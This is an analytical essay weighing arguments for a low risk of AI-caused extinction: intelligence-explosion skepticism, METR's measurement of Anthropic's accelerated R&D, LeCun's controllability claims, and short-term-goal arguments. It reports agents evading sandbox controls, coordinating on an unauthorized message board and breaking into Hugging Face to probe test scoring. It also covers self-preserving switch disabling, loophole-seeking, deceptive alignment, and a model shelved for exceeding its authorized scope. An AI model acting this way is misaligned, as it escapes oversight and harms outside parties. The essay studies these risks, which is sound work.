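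Slow adoption still offers some protection against a system that escapes human control. If people run power stations and weapons without AI, a rogue system has to break into them or persuade somebody to let it in, and someone might notice each attempt. That protection depends on how secure the equipment is, and it shrinks as organizations connect more equipment to AI.

How much slow adoption lowers someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on where they think the risk comes from. Suppose someone would otherwise put the chance of extinction at 10%, and slow adoption removed all of the risk from ordinary commercial use. Their estimate would fall below 1% only if they thought more than nine tenths of the original risk came from commercial use, and less than a tenth from developers' own systems, armed forces and deliberate attacks combined.

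## Why some researchers doubt runaway self-improvement

An AI system might design a better successor, which would design a better one still, until AI had far surpassed people. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Cautious customers couldn't slow it down if the developer used each system only to build the next one. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that it would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. If he was right, people would have little time to notice and repair a flaw, so the idea appears in many arguments for a high probability of extinction. Practitioners who doubt his prediction expect AI to improve in steps that people can test and correct.

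### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. In November 2017, while working at Google, he published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Chollet thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on misunderstandings about what intelligence is and how self-improving systems behave. Nine days later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky set out only to show that Chollet's arguments fail, so even a fully successful reply would not show that an explosion is likely.

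Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. He thinks human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He concludes that improving an AI's brain alone could not make it arbitrarily intelligent, because its senses, body and environment would have to develop too.

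Yudkowsky replies that the theorem's average includes worlds without any patterns, where the past is no guide to the future. In our world, some methods work on far more problems than others. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin, because it estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. People can solve a wider range of problems, since they can also learn that heads and tails alternate, which the rule can't, and they have walked on the Moon despite having evolved on Earth.

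Chollet is right about the "no free lunch" theorem, but it doesn't settle how much experience a general learner needs in each new environment. Yudkowsky points out that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, and that an AI might master an octopus's body in three days. Neither had a way to estimate the amount.

Chollet also argues that a brain achieves little on its own. Children who grow up without human contact don't acquire language, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all nearly alike. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's, so we can learn little from his life about a machine with either advantage. Similarly, the fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that humans can't.

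The chimpanzee comparison supports Chollet's argument more than Yudkowsky acknowledges. Humans with much the same brains as ours went tens of thousands of years without building rockets, and the main changes in that time were to their tools and shared knowledge. Still, differences among people are a poor guide to the limits of machines that developers can copy and speed up.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence is all in the brain, because human thinking also depends on the body and emotions. She therefore doubts that developers could reach human-level AI just by matching the brain's computing power and finding the right software. Her argument is strongest against AI that thinks as people do, but a system that thinks differently might still be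 very good at AI research, most of which happens on computers.

Because human ability depends so much on shared tools and knowledge, Chollet expects "civilization as a whole" to create superhuman AI. He thinks a single AI could no more build something smarter than itself than a single person could. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play out a whole game in moments and determine who won. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between Go and the problems that people solve, though he acknowledged that somebody might find one. AI research resembles Go in that a program can measure whether a new training method works, but the experiment may take weeks and use a lot of computing power.

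Yudkowsky disagrees most directly with Chollet's claim that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had only today's computers. He guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold, and that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's researchers at most fivefold. So he too expects progress to speed up much less than the input when only one input improves, but he thinks the resulting speedup would still be dramatic.

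Chollet's last argument is that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Better robots help build better robots, and richer investors can invest more, but something else always becomes the limit. His main example is science, where he argues that physics progressed no faster from 1950 to 2000 than in the half-century before, even though each advance took far more effort. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people found ways around its bottlenecks. He broadly accepts that science has recently progressed at a steady rate, but blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single AI.

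Chollet has the stronger argument here. The world economy grew while the number of workers and machines also grew, so its growth doesn't show what a system can do by improving itself with fixed resources. Yudkowsky also gives no evidence that bureaucracy is what holds science back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required ever more research effort. It is still unclear whether AI research will follow the same pattern once AI systems do the work.

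### A formula for the disagreement

Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own successors, while the supply of computers and other outside resources stays the same. Let A be their capability, starting at 1, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1+k)

The proportional growth rate is then A^k, so each gain slows the next proportional gain if k is negative and speeds it up if k is positive.

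| k | Capability at time t | At t = 0.5 | At t = 1 | At t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 + t | 1.5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| −0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 0 | e^t | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | (1 − t/2)^−2 | 1.8 | 4 | 400 |

With k at 0.5, capability becomes infinite at t = 2. That is physically impossible, so the equation would have to stop holding before then, but capability might already be enormous. Chollet's claim that intelligence improves "at a roughly linear pace" corresponds to k = −1. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. At t = 0.5, the k = 0.5 curve is less than a fifth above the linear one.

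The result also depends on how researchers measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, has recently risen by about 14 points a year for the best models. This growth is linear if each point represents the same amount of capability, but exponential if each point represents the same percentage improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. A true explosion would show up on either scale, because the logarithm of the last curve also becomes infinite at t = 2.

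A negative k rules out an explosion, but AI could still become very capable. With k at −0.5, capability still reaches 100 times its starting level at t = 18, and it never stops growing. Chollet expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually. Slower growth lowers the risk for the century only if people use the extra time well.

### Experiments, computing power and judgment

Practitioners who cite bottlenecks are in effect arguing that k is negative. If an AI system becomes ten times better at writing code but its experiments still take just as long, its successor won't arrive ten times sooner.

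Cunningham and colleagues show how an acceleration can be only a temporary "growth spurt" if AI can speed up just part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Making it infinitely fast cuts the total to 50, so speeding it up can at most double the overall speed. Some processes also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

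Experiments may be one such bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 to train models it later released, and most of the rest for experiments. If better ideas can't make up for fewer experiments, the supply of chips limits how fast AI research can progress. But a more capable system might choose its experiments better and need fewer. Attempts to estimate how far labor can replace experiments in AI research have been inconclusive.

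Practitioners also doubt that AI can replace human judgment about which ideas to pursue. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that handle increasingly complex tasks, but said that people still set the priorities. It also warned that bottlenecks would likely keep overall progress from matching the growth in code and experiments. Two months later, OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its newest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for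 long.

AI progress could also accelerate in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI systems might rapidly improve at the narrow abilities, where programs can check the results, while still struggling with most jobs. This could leave the economy largely unchanged and still be dangerous, because the narrow abilities probably include hacking.

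### Estimating the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, have made a rough estimate that bears on the sign of k. They multiply three quantities, and AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

They begin with how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. By the estimates they use, algorithms became three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers needed a third as much computing power to reach the same result. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. Next comes the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at 6.5, with each extra ECI point multiplying capability by e, or about 2.7. The third quantity, r, is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more ECI point. The condition is

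1 × r × 6.5 > 1

so r has to be at least 0.15. In other words, each new point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, which makes k negative. They add that the 9% seems to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

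The result is sensitive to the estimates used. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once you count every stage of training. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. But if research effort has lately been growing sixfold a year, the threshold rises to 25%. Companies don't publish the data that would narrow this range, such as how much they spend on running agents for research.

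The calculation also leaves out revenue. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. A company's progress could therefore accelerate even if k were slightly negative, as long as suppliers could keep up with its orders.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Staff's reports of their own productivity, on which the 9% partly depends, are weak evidence. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The amount of code produced is also an unreliable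 measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized the sample size and question wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in a risk report. For METR's own study, its researchers then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They published the results on 5 November.

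METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, either because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to such tests. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

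The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. When Anthropic's scores jumped in the spring, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible explanations, including a single unusual result, an unusually large increase in training compute, and researchers who had become more productive with AI. The unreleased models make a single lucky result less likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

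Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that one coauthor received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

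The redactions matter especially for the argument about bottlenecks. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic withheld the analysis behind that statement. The public material suggests that something still limits the gains. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the staff greatly overestimated the benefit, or most of it didn't lead to faster model improvement.

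### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI's own measurements, published on 18 November, suggest a much smaller acceleration. On its internal version of the ECI, the company's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's figure for the industry since late 2024 was 14 points a year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster, but the comparison is loose because it uses two versions of the index and two periods. The OpenAI average also includes months before its researchers used agents heavily, so it could hide a recent acceleration.

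Agent use rose far more than the pace of progress. By October, the typical OpenAI researcher had agents working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, 11 times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, this cost about $2,400 per researcher per day. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate relies on answers to a hypothetical question, but it is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

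OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report, also tracks how often agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In the most recent months, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write software for running models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

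In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and former Microsoft engineer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that forecasters rely too much on tidy tests. He calculates that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. His comparison is weakened by the possibility, which OpenAI acknowledges about its own figures, that researchers change which tasks they delegate as agents improve. If they hand over harder ones, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better.

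These results don't necessarily conflict with METR's. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so part of its rapid gain may have been catching up. OpenAI may also get less out of its agents than Anthropic does. But if AI had already set off a general explosion in AI research, OpenAI should have seen more than a 17% increase, given how heavily it uses agents.

### What would confirm or refute Chollet

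METR's findings already count against one of Chollet's premises. If most of a doubling in speed came from AI systems doing researchers' work, then the researchers' limited time and ability had been a significant bottleneck. Someone could still defend the premise by doubting the 80% figure, and the redactions make that doubt hard to dismiss.

A single doubling doesn't refute his conclusion, because positive and negative values of k can both produce one. If AI took over half of the work and did it instantly, research would go twice as fast and then stay at that speed until AI could help with the other half. Suppose instead that the pace doubles each time research makes as much progress as used to take two years. After the first doubling, the next would take a year, then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did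 not take part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She and Chollet's supporters disagree about whether it compounds.

Refuting Chollet would require the pace of progress to keep rising over several generations of models, by more than the growth in chips, staff and spending can explain. The rise would have to appear at more than one company, and on real work as well as tests. His view would gain support if the pace settled at around twice the old rate while agent use kept multiplying, or if progress slowed as soon as the supply of chips grew more slowly. Companies might also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive urged in September, and then a flat curve would be weak evidence about k.

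Researchers could learn more from an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labor and computing power and compares their progress. They note that the experiment would be cheaper if AI agents supplied the extra labor. The company would also have to publish the results, and Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report would apply to those results too.

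## Confidence that ordinary engineering can keep AI under control

LeCun expects AI to become smarter than people eventually, so the weakness of today's models can only temporarily justify his estimate of a less than 0.01% chance of extinction. His estimate also depends on controllability optimism, the view that engineers can keep even a very capable system under human direction, much as they have made other dangerous machines safe.

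LeCun defended that view at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for it. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary on the event, Tegmark said his side was claiming only that the risk wasn't zero, and LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both claims could be true, since a risk as small as 0.01% is still above zero. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate. LeCun and Mitchell won by gaining 4% of the vote, according to Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

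### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Before the debate, LeCun told Rudyard Griffiths of the Canadian outlet The Hub that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and chimpanzees did. He said that orangutans, which did not evolve that way, have no desire to dominate anybody, and that the smartest people generally aren't the ones who want to lead. He therefore expects engineers to build machines that are more intelligent than people but "subservient to us".

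These examples are good evidence that intelligence doesn't have to come with a desire for power. But the usual argument that AI could take over doesn't depend on such a desire. Bengio told Griffiths that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, because a system has to survive until it achieves its goal. To survive, it may need to control its surroundings, including the people who could switch it off.

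Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a task, and it will succeed unless somebody switches it off first. The chance of that is 10%. Disabling the switch raises the agent's chance of success from 90% to 100%, so an agent that picks the action with the best chance of success will disable it, even though it has no fear of death and no interest in power.

Engineers can change that calculation by penalizing the agent for touching the switch. If success is worth 1 point and the penalty is more than 0.1 points, the agent does better by leaving the switch alone. LeCun's best answer to Bengio is therefore that engineers will give AI systems the right objectives. His point about orangutans adds little to that answer, because whether engineers can do this reliably doesn't depend on where human ambition comes from.

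In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio adds that someone might deliberately give a system the goal of self-preservation, for instance because they value intelligence more than humanity. LeCun responds to the threat of deliberate misuse by arguing that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. Bengio replies that this may not help if attackers have the advantage. For example, they could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders would still have to find a cure.

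### Objectives and guardrails

In 2023 LeCun told Griffiths that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". He bet that within five years they would disappear and be replaced by systems that are easier to steer and can plan. In late 2026 they are still the industry's main product, and his bet has about a year and a half left.

He calls his alternative objective-driven AI. As Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* summarizes his opening statement, people would give such a system a set of objectives and safety constraints, and could also build in emotions such as empathy. Using its world model, a simple version would choose the action a that minimizes

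T(a) + P₁(a) + P₂(a) + …

Here T measures how far the predicted result falls short of the task, and each P is a penalty for breaking one safety rule, or guardrail. A household robot might have a very large penalty for any action it predicts will injure someone. The system would calculate the penalties every time it plans, so a cleverly worded request couldn't make it ignore them. By contrast, users often find wordings that get a language model to comply with dangerous requests it was trained to refuse.

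A guardrail of this kind can only prevent harm that the world model predicts. If the robot doesn't predict that a child is behind the door, it will open the door too fast. Better world models would reduce such accidents, so in this respect a more capable system should be safer.

Bengio's main objection is that more capable AI systems could be better at finding loopholes in their safety specifications. People can't write down everything they would find unacceptable, so they give a system an approximate safety specification along with its main goal. If the system can easily achieve the goal without violating any reasonable interpretation of the specification, there is no problem. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it may find one that follows the wording of the specification but defeats its purpose. Bengio compares this to a team of lawyers who maximize a company's profit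 within the letter of the law. Legislators can close each loophole once they notice it, but he doubts that people would get many chances to do so against a system far better than any lawyer.

Mitchell said in the debate that it's a fallacy to imagine an AI that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks the common sense to understand their requests. By her reasoning, a machine that wiped out humanity because someone told it to fix climate change wouldn't be very intelligent. She is probably right that a highly capable system would know what people meant, but knowing this doesn't guarantee that the system would aim at it. Tax lawyers, for example, usually know what the legislature meant and look for loopholes anyway.

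LeCun admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built his design, "so we don't know if it works", though he also said that he had a solution and wasn't worried. 박 reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he was more positive about language models, saying that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. This is odd, because he has called them intrinsically unsafe. His reassurance also covers only answers, whereas an agent has to respect limits through hundreds of actions that nobody checks one by one.

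### Jet engines and second chances

LeCun thinks making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. Nobody could have explained in 1930 how to build a safe turbojet, because turbojets didn't exist yet. Engineers worked out the details later, and turbojets became so reliable that people now fly without worrying. He expects AI to need the same long effort. Developers would start with a system about as smart as a mouse, run it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), correct its behavior, and only then build something smarter. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. He also said no all-powerful AI can suddenly appear, because AI advances gradually and in many separate fields.

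The comparison is a fair answer to people who demand a complete safety plan for machines that nobody has designed. But aviation also became safer because investigators learned from crashes. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, manufacturers learned from the wreckage how metal fatigue weakens a pressurized cabin. They could then build better planes because the crashes had killed only the people on board. Tegmark argued in the debate that iterative refinement may work for less powerful technologies but not for superhuman intelligence, since people might not survive the first serious failure.

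Suppose the first AI system able to overpower humanity has a 10% chance of doing so, and engineers then halve the risk with each new generation. The total risk over all generations is about 19%, and more than half of it comes from the first. To keep the total below 1%, the first system's risk would have to be about 0.5% or less. So iteration can support a low estimate of extinction risk only if developers have learned most of what they need from weaker systems before they build the first one able to overpower humanity.

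Yann LeCun expects AI to progress gradually, which is a reason to think ordinary engineering can keep it under control. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults should mostly be familiar. A deceptively aligned system would be an exception, because it behaves well only while it is weak. Tests on weaker systems can't fully reproduce the situation in which it would behave differently, however small the steps between models are.

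LeCun also told Griffiths that if people can't make AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". He cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, as ideas that people abandoned because they were too dangerous. Orion is a weak example of voluntary restraint, because a 1963 treaty made the spacecraft illegal to fly by banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Bengio, by contrast, points to fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, who continued to profit from products that harmed other people. He adds that when a risk is very uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time.

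### Direct access to the weights

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, argued in more technical terms that AI can be controlled in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering". That is a hundred times LeCun's figure and at the upper edge of what counts as a low estimate in this report.

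Their argument starts from the fact that developers can read and change every weight, which is another word for most of a model's parameters. During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect the model's error L, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

w → w − η ∂L/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. Parents and employers can reward or punish behavior, but they can't adjust the connections in someone's brain that produced it. Developers can adjust a model's connections, run the same model through thousands of controlled experiments, and restore an earlier copy if they don't like the result.

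Evolution lacked this access too. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection. They can only set up general drives and a brain that learns. People ended up with aims that don't match what evolution selected for, which is why they use contraception. Pessimists about AI often cite this mismatch as a warning about training. Belrose and Pope think the comparison is misleading, because training repeatedly and directly adjusts the system that will act. Belrose has also said that the argument applies to almost any AI that developers align by adjusting its weights, not only to language models.

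*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. A developer can print out billions of weights without learning whether the model would deceive anyone. Researchers will probably learn to interpret the weights eventually, but progress is slow and may come too late. This is a serious objection to relying on inspection, but a weaker one to the claim about training, because the training formula works even if nobody knows what any particular weight does.

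Underspecification is a problem here too. Suppose one model answers truthfully because it aims to be honest, and another because it expects a check. If they give the same answers, the formula doesn't favor the honest one. Belrose and Pope reply that secret scheming uses parts of the network that training could put to better use, so training should remove it. That seems plausible for constant, elaborate plotting. But a mere disposition to behave differently when nobody is checking might take up so little of the network that training would do little to remove it.

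The claim that control is easier than pessimists think is not enough to support the estimate of 1%. In a comment on Byrnes's post, one reader accepts that people could get a lot of useful work out of AI systems they can oversee, but argues that they would eventually want to delegate tasks too hard for any human to check. They would then need a way to use trusted systems to align smarter ones, and the reader doesn't think an estimate below 1% is right without a concrete proposal for doing so.

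For the chance of extinction to be as low as 1%, control has to work for nearly every AI system powerful enough to be dangerous, including those that careless developers build. The comparison with raising children shows how hard that is. Most people grow up to be decent, and developers have better tools than parents, but more than one American adult in a hundred has been to prison.

### People with narrow tools

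In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They also assume for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI that carries out plans over years. But they doubt that such an AI could defeat people who have AI tools of their own, so their argument doesn't rely on every powerful system being obedient.

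They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can evaluate the design before anyone builds it. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until its results are known. They argue that an AI could take control only if it were more powerful than future people equipped with excellent AI that has short-term goals. That would require AI with long-term goals to be much more useful than AI with short-term goals in several key fields.

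Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Businesses and countries are similarly hard to predict, since so many people react to each other. They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above and members of parliament 0.7. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If raw cognitive ability were the key to long-term decisions, companies would presumably have hired smarter chief executives.

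Like Chollet's point about people with high IQs, the Swedish figures rely on differences among people, which are a poor guide to machines. Executives also owe their jobs to ambition, connections and charm. And an AI might not need to see far ahead to win a conflict if it could react faster than its opponents from day to day. A reader commented below the essay that an AI needs to find only one strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does.

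Chess is an awkward precedent for them because it shows that a person with a tool can lose the advantage to a better tool. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. The same needn't happen in politics or war, because the real world is much less predictable than chess.

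Barak and Edelman also base their argument on how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning on a long task, a system may receive a reward only at the end. If any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching that reward shrinks as the task gets longer, as in the formula for compounding errors, so the system soon has almost no successes to learn from. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and saw little reason for long-term goals to emerge from such training.

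Reinforcement learning has had much more success outside games since 2022 than the "very limited success" they described. But a plan for world domination might take years, and even Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of only 12 hours, so nobody has yet tested their main claim.

Short-term training may also be less protective than they think. As a comment on the cross-posted essay points out, a model that acquired a long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training to keep that goal from being changed. Many different long-term goals would therefore produce good performance. This doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a goal, but if it did, people couldn't count on their supposedly narrow tools to take their side.

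Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI to make software provably secure, which would protect against both human and AI attackers. This is one of the most practical ideas in the debate and would make one route to catastrophe less likely, but it works only if organizations adopt the secure software before they are attacked. Barak and Edelman don't estimate the probability of extinction, and they set aside the risk that people will use AI to build weapons.

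### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a test of their hacking abilities. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

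LeCun blames the people who ran the test. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Fortune in an interview summarized in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, likewise blames "bad engineering practices". He said in an interview (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*) that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad things could get. In his view, OpenAI ran "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents do anything and even encouraged them.

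This explanation has considerable merit. OpenAI was deliberately testing the agents' ability to hack, and better isolation would have stopped them. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the recent cases have generally been security incidents. He thinks better security may be a more attainable first step than alignment, which seems much harder to him. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents hated people or wanted to rule them, so LeCun and Jordan are right to reject that story.

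But "exactly what they've been asked to do" is an overstatement. OpenAI had put controls in place to keep the agents off the internet, and it hadn't asked the agents to get around them. Anthropic also came to put more emphasis on the models' behavior in its own incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it described these mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, the company said, according to Hall, that the faulty setups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models had gone through with them because of biased reasoning and recklessness.

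The break-in also bears on Barak and Edelman's distinction. The agents attacked an outside company to try to understand a test's scoring, which is a short-term goal. Giving AI systems only short-term goals may prevent them from planning a takeover, but it doesn't keep them from doing serious damage.

Even LeCun's preferred explanation of the break-in is a problem for his argument. In June 2023 he said that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes, as Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) reports. Three years later, by his own account, one of the leading AI companies was using terrible sandboxes. OpenAI didn't give its agents unlimited power, so the break-in doesn't strictly contradict him. But a low estimate of the risk requires developers to take the necessary precautions, and calling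 an accident preventable means only that they could have taken them. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible, but Bessent concluded that companies must answer for such failures, while LeCun concluded that there was nothing to fear.

### Two explanations and the shelved model

If bad engineering fully explains the break-in, such incidents should become rare at companies that repair their sandboxes, even as their models improve, and models should respect clearly stated limits. If the models' own conduct also contributed, developers should keep finding models that exceed their authority in well-designed tests and in ordinary work, where no sandbox has failed.

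The two explanations are compatible, since a break-out requires both a gap in the sandbox and an agent that exploits it. Suppose one test in ten has a gap, and agents exploit 5% of the gaps. A thousand tests would produce five break-outs on average. Making either gaps or exploitation ten times rarer would cut the average to 0.5, so an engineer could reasonably start with whichever is easier to fix.

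That calculation assumes that the number of gaps doesn't depend on the agents, but a more capable agent may escape a sandbox that held its predecessor. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that a smart and motivated collective of 10,000 agents will eventually "figure out a way". Developers would then have to improve their sandboxes with every new model, and they couldn't be sure that last year's tests were still adequate.

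Tests of OpenAI's next model provided some evidence about which explanation is better. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Leaky sandboxes can't easily explain this. If the model had only been doing what people asked, OpenAI could have repaired its test environment and released the model on schedule.

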